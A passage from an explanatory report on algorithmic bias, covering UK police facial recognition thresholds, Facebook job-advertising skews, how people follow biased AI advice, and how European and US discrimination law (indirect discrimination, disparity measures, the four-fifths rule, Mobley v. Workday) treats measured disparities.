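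The fall from 56 to 14 per cent has two possible explanations. Many of the lost matches may have been false, in which case the higher threshold mostly spared officers wasted work. But the police may have lost many real leads, if blurred pictures from security cameras produce low scores even for the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 per cent of correct matches, but most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well posed. To find out which explanation is right, the police would need to follow up a sample of the lost matches.

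Officials have refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office said that when the right person is in the database, the algorithm finds them in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives were large.

In its defence, the Home Office says that trained staff review every possible match and that officers must find other evidence before acting on one. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody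 had told it about the bias until the previous week, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

A police inspectorate examined the searches in 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. That is well above both 2024 figures, though the inspectors may have counted differently. They also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

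### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers and almost the same database. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 (the scale differs from the old algorithm's), the new algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody when the volunteer was not in it. It made no errors, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

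Outside that range, differences returned. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found 95.3 per cent of Black men and 90.2 per cent of Black women. But when both algorithms made mistakes, the new one still spread them more evenly. The next table compares false positives at settings where the overall rates were similar.

| Algorithm and threshold | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
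| Existing algorithm, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Replacement, 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The differences in the second row were not statistically significant. So the threshold was not the only source of the disparity, and a better algorithm can remove much of it. The evaluation compared two finished products, so it cannot show whether Idemia reduced the disparity with better training data or in some other way. Police were also using version 5.5 of the old algorithm when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which quotes the vendor, Cognitec, as saying that its updates had greatly reduced bias.

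The perfect score may overstate the system's accuracy. The test included 60 Black women. If 3 per cent of Black women had a lookalike in the database close enough to cause a false match, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in six. The real database also has about a hundred times as many photographs, which gives a stranger's face more chances to match someone. Poor images can lower the scores of correct matches, so the range of thresholds that produce no errors may be narrower with security camera pictures, or may not exist.

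The Home Office seems to accept that the laboratory's result will not settle the matter. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, it promises to monitor accuracy and differences between groups once the system is in use, and allows the police to change the settings later. The events of 2024 could then be repeated if the new threshold also produces fewer leads than forces want. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a new law and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

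### Job advertisements and the price of attention

An advertising system can also produce a disparity when neither its data nor its settings are at fault, because advertisers compete more for some people's attention than for others'. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They set it to reach men and women alike, but Facebook showed it to about 20 per cent more men than women. They had the figures on views, clicks and costs by age, sex and country that any advertiser gets.

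Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, which is evidence against the explanation that the system had learned from past behaviour that women ignore such advertisements. The gap in how often men and women were shown the advertisement also did not vary with women's education or employment in each country, as it might have if the system had learned local prejudice.

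Price was the explanation that fitted the evidence. Advertisers pay more to reach women, especially younger women, because they make many household purchases. Suppose a thousand views cost £5 for men and £6 for women. An advertiser who spends £300 on each group will get 60,000 views from men and 50,000 from women, or 20 per cent more from men. A system that buys the cheapest views will favour men further. Lambrecht and Tucker found similar price differences on other large platforms.

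Cleaning Facebook's training data would not change what other companies bid. An advertiser could set aside more money to reach women, but that requires targeting ads by sex. To prevent discrimination, Facebook has barred job advertisers in the United States from doing this since 2019.

Price does not explain every disparity in online advertising, though. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs with the same target audience. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90 per cent male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was about 85 per cent female. Higher prices for reaching women would have skewed both audiences towards men. The platform's predictions about who would respond to each advertisement are a more likely cause, and those predictions do depend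 on data. European equality bodies have since ruled on differences like those between the lumber and cashier audiences.

### How people use a model's advice

Some disparities come from how people use a system. South Wales Police officers can photograph someone in the street with a smartphone and check the face against police databases. In 2025, 24 per cent of the people they scanned were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. There were only 271 scans, so this is about 65 people, compared with about 30 if the officers' choices had matched arrests. A perfectly accurate algorithm would not change this difference, because officers choose whom to scan before the algorithm runs. Arrest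 figures also depend on policing, so they are not a neutral baseline.

Other problems arise from how people use a system's output. British guidance treats a face match as a lead to check, but police inspectors found that some investigators did not know this and a few had relied too heavily on matches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their conclusion that people "could be incorrectly identified or arrested". So the human check that the Home Office relies on to contain the algorithm's bias is sometimes missing. In the United States, a retailer's staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of bad matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

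Experiments suggest that people often fail to correct biased advice even when they have time to think. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, using CVs of similar quality that hinted at the candidates' race. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of each race equally often. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Some were swayed by advice they rated as poor.

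One remedy, a test of unconscious associations, had a modest effect. Participants who took it before they started were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job. The hiring decisions were hypothetical, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might read the CVs more carefully.

For the European Commission study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. This is an argument for improving the model, since better advice would have led to fairer decisions. It is also evidence against relying on human oversight to catch remaining bias.

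Results from field studies are less uniform. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, but they corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias. In Kentucky, judges' discretion added a disparity. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants with the same score. The recommendation was the same for both groups, so removing bias from the score could not have closed that gap.

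Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia departed from risk scores by being lenient with young defendants. The scores correctly rated the young as more likely to reoffend, but the judges apparently thought that young people were less to blame, a reason for leniency that many people would accept. An audit of the scores alone would have predicted much harsher treatment of the young than they received.

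In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) calculated that if the county had followed the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff told the researchers that they considered the family's circumstances and the limits of the score. The 20-point figure is hypothetical, since the county never relied on the score alone, and a smaller gap does not prove that the staff chose the right families. But the staff had information about each family that the algorithm lacked and the authority to disagree with it, whereas participants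 in the hiring experiments had little more than a CV and a recommendation.

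## From a measured disparity to a finding of discrimination in Europe

European courts apply a series of tests and weigh the circumstances of each case to decide whether a difference between groups is unlawful. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out that a fairness measure alone cannot determine the outcome.

The EU's tests come mainly from four directives, which member states write into national law. National judges can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directives mean, and then decide the case themselves. Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets very similar tests, which stayed in force after Britain left the EU.

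### Protected grounds and areas of life

A discrimination claim must be based on a characteristic that the law protects in the relevant area of life. The EU directives do not protect people on the basis of poverty in any area. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that the directives offer the widest protection at work, covering racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. A bank whose model disadvantages disabled borrowers may therefore comply with the directives but break British law, which also covers disability in services.

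A model can also sort people in ways that legislators did not foresee. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch insurers charged some drivers more because their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. A developer can calculate any fairness measure for people with and without a letter in their address, but those who are treated worse have no discrimination claim unless they can connect the difference with a protected characteristic.

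Discrimination can also be harder to establish when it depends on two protected characteristics together. In the laboratory test of police face searches, Black women had far more false matches than Black men or white people. But in *Parris* the Court of Justice held that age and sexual orientation could not together establish discrimination if neither did so alone. A Black woman might therefore have to argue her case as one about race or about sex, and the average for either group would understate how often Black women are falsely matched.

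### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

An organisation generally cannot justify direct discrimination, meaning less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) notes that there are exceptions, especially for age, and that a women's clothing brand may recruit only women to model in its advertising. But a hiring model that deducts points for being a woman would normally be unlawful, however accurate its predictions were.

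Meding (2025) stresses in *It's complicated* that EU law does not require intent to discriminate, even for direct discrimination. British courts take the same view. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled against Eastleigh council, which let people over pension age swim free, intending only to help pensioners. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not.

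At age 61, pension age was a perfect proxy for sex. Most proxies are less exact, and the Court of Justice has not always treated them consistently. In *Dekker* it ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for that reason. In *Jyske Finans* a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a customer born outside the EU. The Court found no direct ethnic discrimination, because country of birth does not determine ethnic origin. In *Kalliri* it treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for Greek police recruits as indirect sex discrimination, although the rule excluded most women.

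Measures of proxy strength do not match the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. If one in 20 women in a pool of applicants is pregnant, pregnancy scores only 0.525 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 that Ceccon and colleagues use, because it reveals almost nothing about the sex of the other 19. Height would score far higher. Yet the Court treats a rule about pregnancy as direct discrimination and a rule about height as indirect.

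Amazon developed a CV-screening model, which it says it never used, that marked down CVs mentioning a women's chess team or an all-women's college. These penalties are harder to classify. Weerts and colleagues think a court could treat them as either direct or indirect discrimination, but they cite other scholars who doubt that attendance at a women's college is a neutral criterion. The classification matters because Amazon could try to justify the penalties only if the court treated them as indirect discrimination.

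Using a proxy can also be direct discrimination, depending on the reason for using it. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and below two metres elsewhere. It said it wanted to stop tampering. The company's rule mentioned only a district, and the shopkeeper who complained was not Roma. The Court of Justice still told the Bulgarian court to examine whether the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, and to take into account that it had blamed Roma for the tampering without producing evidence.

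### Why an indirect claim needs no proof about intent or data

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that indirect discrimination depends on the effect of a practice, so an organisation cannot defend itself by proving that it meant no harm.

The legal definition does not mention training data either. A claimant can succeed without showing that the training data contained prejudice, and showing that the data was accurate is not enough for an organisation to win. The EU AI Act adds separate duties about data, but breaching them is not part of this test.

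The UK Supreme Court removed a related obstacle in *Essop* (2017), when it held that claimants had to show a disadvantage but did not have to explain why it occurred. The Home Office required staff who wanted promotion to pass a test. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40 per cent of the white rate, and nobody knew why. The ruling should help people whom a model disadvantages through a combination of features that even its developer cannot explain.

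### Whom to compare

To show a disadvantage, a claimant must compare the protected group with people in a similar situation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found no general rule for choosing the comparison group. The Court of Justice rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. In another case, it accepted figures for Bavaria alone because the rule covered only civil servants there.

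The choice of comparison group can decide the outcome. Suppose an employer bans all visible religious symbols. Comparing religious with non-religious staff shows that many religious staff can comply without difficulty. But comparing staff whose faith requires particular clothing with everyone else shows that the whole burden falls on the first group. Weerts and colleagues describe criticism of the Court of Justice for treating such bans as indirect discrimination, when a different comparison would have made them direct discrimination.

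Every fairness measure also involves a choice about whom to compare. Demographic parity compares everyone the system judged, whereas equal opportunity compares only people labelled as deserving. A court might accept the narrower comparison if the labels came from a reliable exam, but would have good reason to reject it if they came from prejudiced assessors.

### How large the disadvantage must be

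The best-known case on statistics began with two British women, Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, who lost their jobs in 1991 after little more than a year. British law let employees claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and the women argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition. The Court of Justice (1999) said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who did and did not meet it with the same proportions for women. The House of Lords' judgment in *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000) gives the figures for 1985, when the government introduced the rule.

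| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked two years | 77.4% | 68.9% | 0.89 |
| Had not worked two years | 22.6% | 31.1% | 1.38 |

On the same figures, women were 11 per cent less likely to qualify, or 38 per cent more likely to miss out. The Court of Justice considered the first row and thought that, on the face of it, the percentage of women was not considerably smaller than that of men. It added that a smaller gap might be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period, and left the decision to the British courts.

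British judges then disagreed about whether the undisputed figures were enough to show discrimination. By 1991 the percentages had moved to 74.5 for men and 67.4 for women. Lord Slynn noted that the gap had narrowed slightly and thought it had been too small to begin with. Lord Goff, like the Court of Appeal, thought the gap was sufficient because it had persisted. The Law Lords decided this point in the women's favour by three to two.

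The Court of Justice adopted none of the simpler rules that the parties proposed. The women wanted any more than minimal difference to count, the British government wanted to require a markedly different impact, and the European Commission suggested a statistically significant one. In other cases the Court has accepted that a rule disadvantaged women when they made up 80 per cent or more of the people affected, while one of its advisers thought 60 per cent would probably be too little. In *CHEZ* it referred to a disadvantage to "far more" people with the protected characteristic, gave no number, and held that the disadvantage need not be especially serious.

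Sometimes the Court needs no statistics. In *Schnorbus*, it considered a German rule that gave priority in legal training to people who had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the disadvantage to women was obvious.

There are good reasons to avoid a fixed threshold. Wachter and colleagues note that the importance of a gap depends on the harm, the group and how long the inequality has lasted. Reliable figures on disability, ethnic origin or sexual orientation often do not exist, so a numerical rule would leave some people without protection. Judges have also worried about a "battle of numbers" that the side with better statisticians would win.

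Statistical significance tests would not solve the problem either. Ferrara recommends such tests, adapted to group size, because a fixed cut-off produces false alarms in small groups and misses real differences in large ones. But Wachter and colleagues point out that with millions of decisions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Significance helps rule out chance, but a judge still has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter.

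### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues wanted to give judges a standard set of figures without deciding cases for them. They had noticed that the Court of Justice sometimes asked only whether women formed a large majority of the people whom a rule disadvantaged. This test works badly for minorities. If a company disadvantages all ten of its Black employees and only ten of its 100 white employees, Black employees are still not a majority of those disadvantaged. The test would have worked badly even for women in the Seymour-Smith case. In 1985, women made up about 47 per cent of the people without two years' service, which is less than a majority, although they were only 36 per cent of those with it and 39 per cent of the workforce.

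Their alternative compares a group's share of the people who get a bad outcome with its share of the people who get a good one. It makes this comparison separately among people who are alike in some relevant respect R, such as the university department to which they applied:

A(R) = members of the protected group with attribute R and a good outcome / everyone with attribute R and a good outcome

D(R) = members of the protected group with attribute R and a bad outcome / everyone with attribute R and a bad outcome

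Conditional demographic disparity exists if D(R) is greater than A(R). Wachter and colleagues illustrate the measure with graduate admissions to six departments at Berkeley, where women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

| Department | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 63% | 66% |
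| D | 49% | 47% |
| E | 64% | 68% |
| F | 52% | 47% |
| All applicants together | 32% | 46% |
| Average of departments, weighted by applicants | 42% | 40% |

Among all applicants, women's share of the rejections was 14 percentage points higher than their share of the admissions. After adjusting for department, it was two points lower. A judge who saw only the unadjusted figures might wrongly suspect that the admissions committees in these six departments favoured men.

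However, the result depends on what the analyst puts in R. Take the hypothetical employer whose model recommends everyone with an unbroken employment history and rejects everyone with a gap. Women are a third of the people it recommends (20 of 60) and three quarters of those it rejects (30 of 40). If R is employment history, the disparity disappears, because everyone with the same history gets the same result. But a woman would challenge the use of employment history itself, and including it in R amounts to assuming that the employer had a good reason to use it.

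Weerts and colleagues object more broadly that each fairness measure contains assumptions, often implicit, about which differences between people are acceptable. They conclude that legal compliance "cannot translate into a single threshold or fairness metric". Meding adds that because the measures conflict, a developer can choose one that makes a system look fair.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Wachter and colleagues themselves say that their measure cannot determine whether a disparity is illegal, and they leave the choice of R and any threshold to the courts. They also warn against searching through every possible R, because some small group will show a disparity by chance. Used this way, the measure seems helpful because it would give both sides the same figures to argue about.

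### Who has to prove what

If a claimant's evidence is strong enough for a court to presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts and the organisation must show that it did not discriminate. A large gap on a fairness measure can help create that presumption, as can research on similar systems or a person's own experience.

In 2022 a Dutch student complained that exam software with a face check often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. According to Weerts and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that her experience, together with research on other face recognition systems, was enough to shift the burden of proof to her university, so she did not need error rates for the software itself. The university then produced login records, and in October 2023 the Institute concluded that the software had not disadvantaged her, though it faulted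 the university's handling of her complaint.

Most people judged by a model have less evidence. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank customer who applies for a loan online and gets an automatic refusal. The customer cannot see the reason, let alone whether the bank refuses a larger share of women than men. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

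Courts have not given claimants a general right to the missing data. In *Kelly*, an applicant for a university course in Ireland wanted information about his competitors, and in *Meister*, a rejected job applicant in Germany wanted to know whom the employer had hired. The Court of Justice held that EU equality law did not entitle them to this information. Refusing to disclose it can still count against an organisation. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand, and the Court required the employer to prove that the system was not discriminatory. That reasoning would apply well to an opaque model, but a claimant would first need figures showing a gap between groups.

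### What counts as a justification

An organisation can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses means that are suitable and necessary to achieve it. British law requires a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In the Seymour-Smith case, the British government said that the two-year rule encouraged employers to recruit. The Court of Justice warned that mere generalisations about encouraging recruitment would not be enough. The majority in the House of Lords nevertheless accepted the government's justification, so the women lost even though they had shown a sufficient disadvantage.

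A developer will probably justify a model by its accuracy. Some scholars expect this defence to succeed in most cases, but Weerts and colleagues object that accuracy is a poor guide when the labels are biased, as they were at St George's, and that a model may do worse in use than in testing. Data quality therefore affects the strength of the defence, since an employer will struggle to show that its model identifies good workers if it cannot show that the labels reflect job performance.

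The means are not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same aim with less discrimination. In the childcare case, the tax authority's model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority observed that eligibility also depended on residence, so officials could have checked whether an applicant was registered in a municipality or had a valid permit. A debiased model could also be evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. If a lender's retrained model predicts repayment as well as the old one but rejects fewer women, the lender will find it hard to argue that it needs the old one.

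Narrowing a gap by making everyone worse off is a poor defence. In *Milkova* and *Cresco* the Court of Justice held that the disadvantaged group must get the same benefits as the favoured group until someone adopts a lawful new rule. A developer who equalises true positive rates by rejecting more qualified men would improve the fairness score without hiring any more women.

### Decisions about deployed systems

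*Bridges* (2020) is the leading British case on algorithmic bias, although the judges did not find that the algorithm was biased. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. He relied partly on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate.

The police had figures on 290 alerts. Of the 102 alerts about women, 82 per cent were wrong, compared with 66 per cent of the 188 about men. These are false discovery rates. Nobody could calculate false positive rates, because the system deleted the faces of people who did not trigger an alert and the police did not know how many men and women had walked past. The manufacturer said its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but it kept the data secret for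 commercial reasons.

The Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached their duty by never trying to find out for themselves whether the software was biased by race or sex. Neither the manufacturer's assurance about its data nor an officer's check of each match was enough. The ruling concerns a public body's duty to investigate, which private companies do not have, and it does not set a threshold at which a difference in error rates becomes unlawful.

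The Dutch student grant agency, DUO, used a much simpler system to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. Its rules gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents, and inspectors visited many of the students with high scores. The system used no information about ethnicity and no trained model.

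Cleaning training data could not have prevented the discrimination in DUO's checks. DUO kept no records of ethnic origin, so at first nobody could measure the effect. Journalists asked lawyers about their clients in cases arising from the checks and found in 2023 that nearly all had a migration background. An official investigation followed, and national statistics later confirmed the pattern. In March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and in November the data protection authority concluded that the checks had been discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside about €61 million to repay students.

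In the Facebook advertising cases, campaigners gathered the evidence by placing advertisements themselves. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, the campaign group Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Among Dutch users, more than 90% of those who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and more than 90% of those who saw one for receptionists were women.

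In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. The figures were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, and Meta did not rebut it or justify the difference. Later that year the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about Facebook's job advertisements in France. The findings of these bodies are not legally binding. Neither body needed to know whether the pattern came from Meta's training data, its users' clicks or the price of advertising. The earlier study of science and technology advertisements suggests that Meta might attribute the pattern to prices, but that would be an argument about whether the difference was justified.

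Such tests are possible because anyone can buy an advertisement and Facebook reports who saw it. A worker locked out by an employer's software has no similar way to test it. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, describe a Black delivery driver who lost access to his work account because a face check did not recognise him. They criticise Germany's draft reform of its equality law for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. The driver cannot tell how often the check fails to recognise other people, because the delivery company and its supplier hold those records.

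## From a measured disparity to liability in the United States

Europe borrowed the idea of indirect discrimination from the United States, where it is called disparate impact and the Supreme Court adopted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). American courts follow a more fixed sequence of steps than European courts do, and the role of statistics in those steps is more settled.

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. This excluded more Black applicants than white ones, and neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because Congress had aimed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".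 This account comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues against such liability.

In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Court made such claims harder to win. An Alaskan salmon cannery had mostly non-white workers in its cannery jobs and mostly white workers elsewhere. The Court held that this contrast proved nothing until the workers identified a specific practice that caused it. Congress reversed another part of the ruling in 1991, which had made it easier for employers to justify a practice, and wrote a three-step test into Title VII:

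1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

An AI screening tool can count as a "particular employment practice". If the elements of a decision process can't be separated, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a worker challenge the whole process, which helps the worker when a model combines hundreds of features.

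A disparate treatment claim depends on the employer's motive, and business necessity is no defence to it. Workers who prove disparate treatment can get punitive damages and compensation for distress, whereas a disparate impact claim under Title VII usually brings only back pay and a court order.

### Two ways to measure a disparity

Title VII sets no minimum size for a disparity. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Their four-fifths guideline is the "80 per cent rule" that Feldman and colleagues built on. Under it, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

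Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the ratio is 0.75, which is below the guideline.

A significance test asks instead how easily chance could have produced the gap. It divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall selection rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women. With p = 140/400 = 0.35, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so the 10-point difference is about 2.1 standard errors. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

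The same selection rates mean much less in a small firm, and a much smaller gap can be significant in a large one.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 8,000 of 20,000 | 7,800 of 20,000 | 0.975 | 2.0 |

Courts treat the four-fifths guideline as a rule of thumb and often give more weight to statistical significance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court wrote that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance was responsible. Many lower courts have since looked for a difference of about two standard deviations. The disparity between the 200 men and 200 women would therefore give a plaintiff a reasonable but not overwhelming start.

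The 20 men and 20 women probably would not, because chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time. In *Fudge v. Providence Fire Department* (1985), a federal appeals court held that when the numbers are small, judges should require a significant difference and not rely on the four-fifths guideline. The Guidelines make a similar exception.

The same appeals court faced the opposite problem in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Over eight years, more than 99 per cent of white police employees and more than 98 per cent of Black ones passed a hair drug test. The ratio of the pass rates was far above four fifths, but the court held that the statistically significant difference was enough for the first step. Other courts may also require the gap to be large enough to matter in practice. A vendor that screens millions of people can expect some statistically significant differences,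 so its dispute with a plaintiff is likely to be about what caused them and whether its screening is justified.

### Clean data is no answer to a measured disparity

Both calculations need only each person's group, whether they applied and whether the tool selected them. They do not use the history of the training data.

The hypothetical employer that reweighed its records until men and women had equal hiring rates would fail both tests. Its model still recommended 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, which is a ratio of 0.5 and a difference of 4.1 standard errors. Even if the employer proved that the weighted records contained no difference between the sexes, a court would still ask it to justify the model.

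Correcting the disparity later in the process might not help either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test, because the Black candidates who failed it never reached the later stage. An employer whose recruiters compensate for a biased screening tool would face the same problem.

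A model trained on biased data has no disparate impact if it selects every group at the same rate. If there is a disparity, a plaintiff can use the biased data to help explain what caused it.

### Where better data can change the result

Data quality matters more once the employer has to show business necessity. The usual evidence is a validation study, which checks whether a selection method predicts job performance. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. It also objected that the mill had studied experienced, white workers, while many of the people taking the tests would be younger, inexperienced and non-white.

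Those are objections to labels and to an unrepresentative sample, made decades before anyone applied them to machine learning. An employer that trains a model on managers' ratings and then validates it against more ratings by the same managers repeats the mill's mistake. Better labels would strengthen the employer's defence, but reweighing would not, because it doesn't make the ratings any less doubtful.

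As in Europe, a debiased model can also serve as the less discriminatory alternative that a plaintiff needs, if the employer knew of it and refused to switch. Cases are harder to decide when the alternative performs slightly worse, as did the one that investigators of Upstart's lending model found. The Office of Legal Counsel would require an alternative to be equally effective, taking cost into account, so the one found for Upstart might not qualify under its standard. Courts have not settled how much accuracy, if any, an organisation must give up.

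An alternative also has to work on the employer's own applicants. In the tests by Black and colleagues, the fairest model in one place was not the fairest in another, so a good score on a public data set would be weak evidence. Plaintiffs rarely have the model or the applicants' records, so only the developer can run a proper search for alternatives. Changing a model because of race or sex can also create legal risk.

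### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on AI hiring, Mobley v. Workday, has not yet reached any of these questions of proof. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Workday answered that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July 2024 she rejected his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that the company could be the employers' agent. This depended on how far the employers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates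 to Workday's software, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

Mobley alleged that Workday's systems relied on biased data and that some rejections arrived within an hour of his application or outside business hours. Lin held that these allegations, together with the number of rejections, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the data was biased.

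The number of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about eight offers for every 100 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But one person's applications are not independent, because a CV that is rejected once may be rejected again for the same nondiscriminatory reason.

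#### The collective action and the evidence

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join a collective action under the federal age discrimination law. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," according to the trade publication HR Dive. In July 2025 she included people screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. More than 15,000 people have joined.

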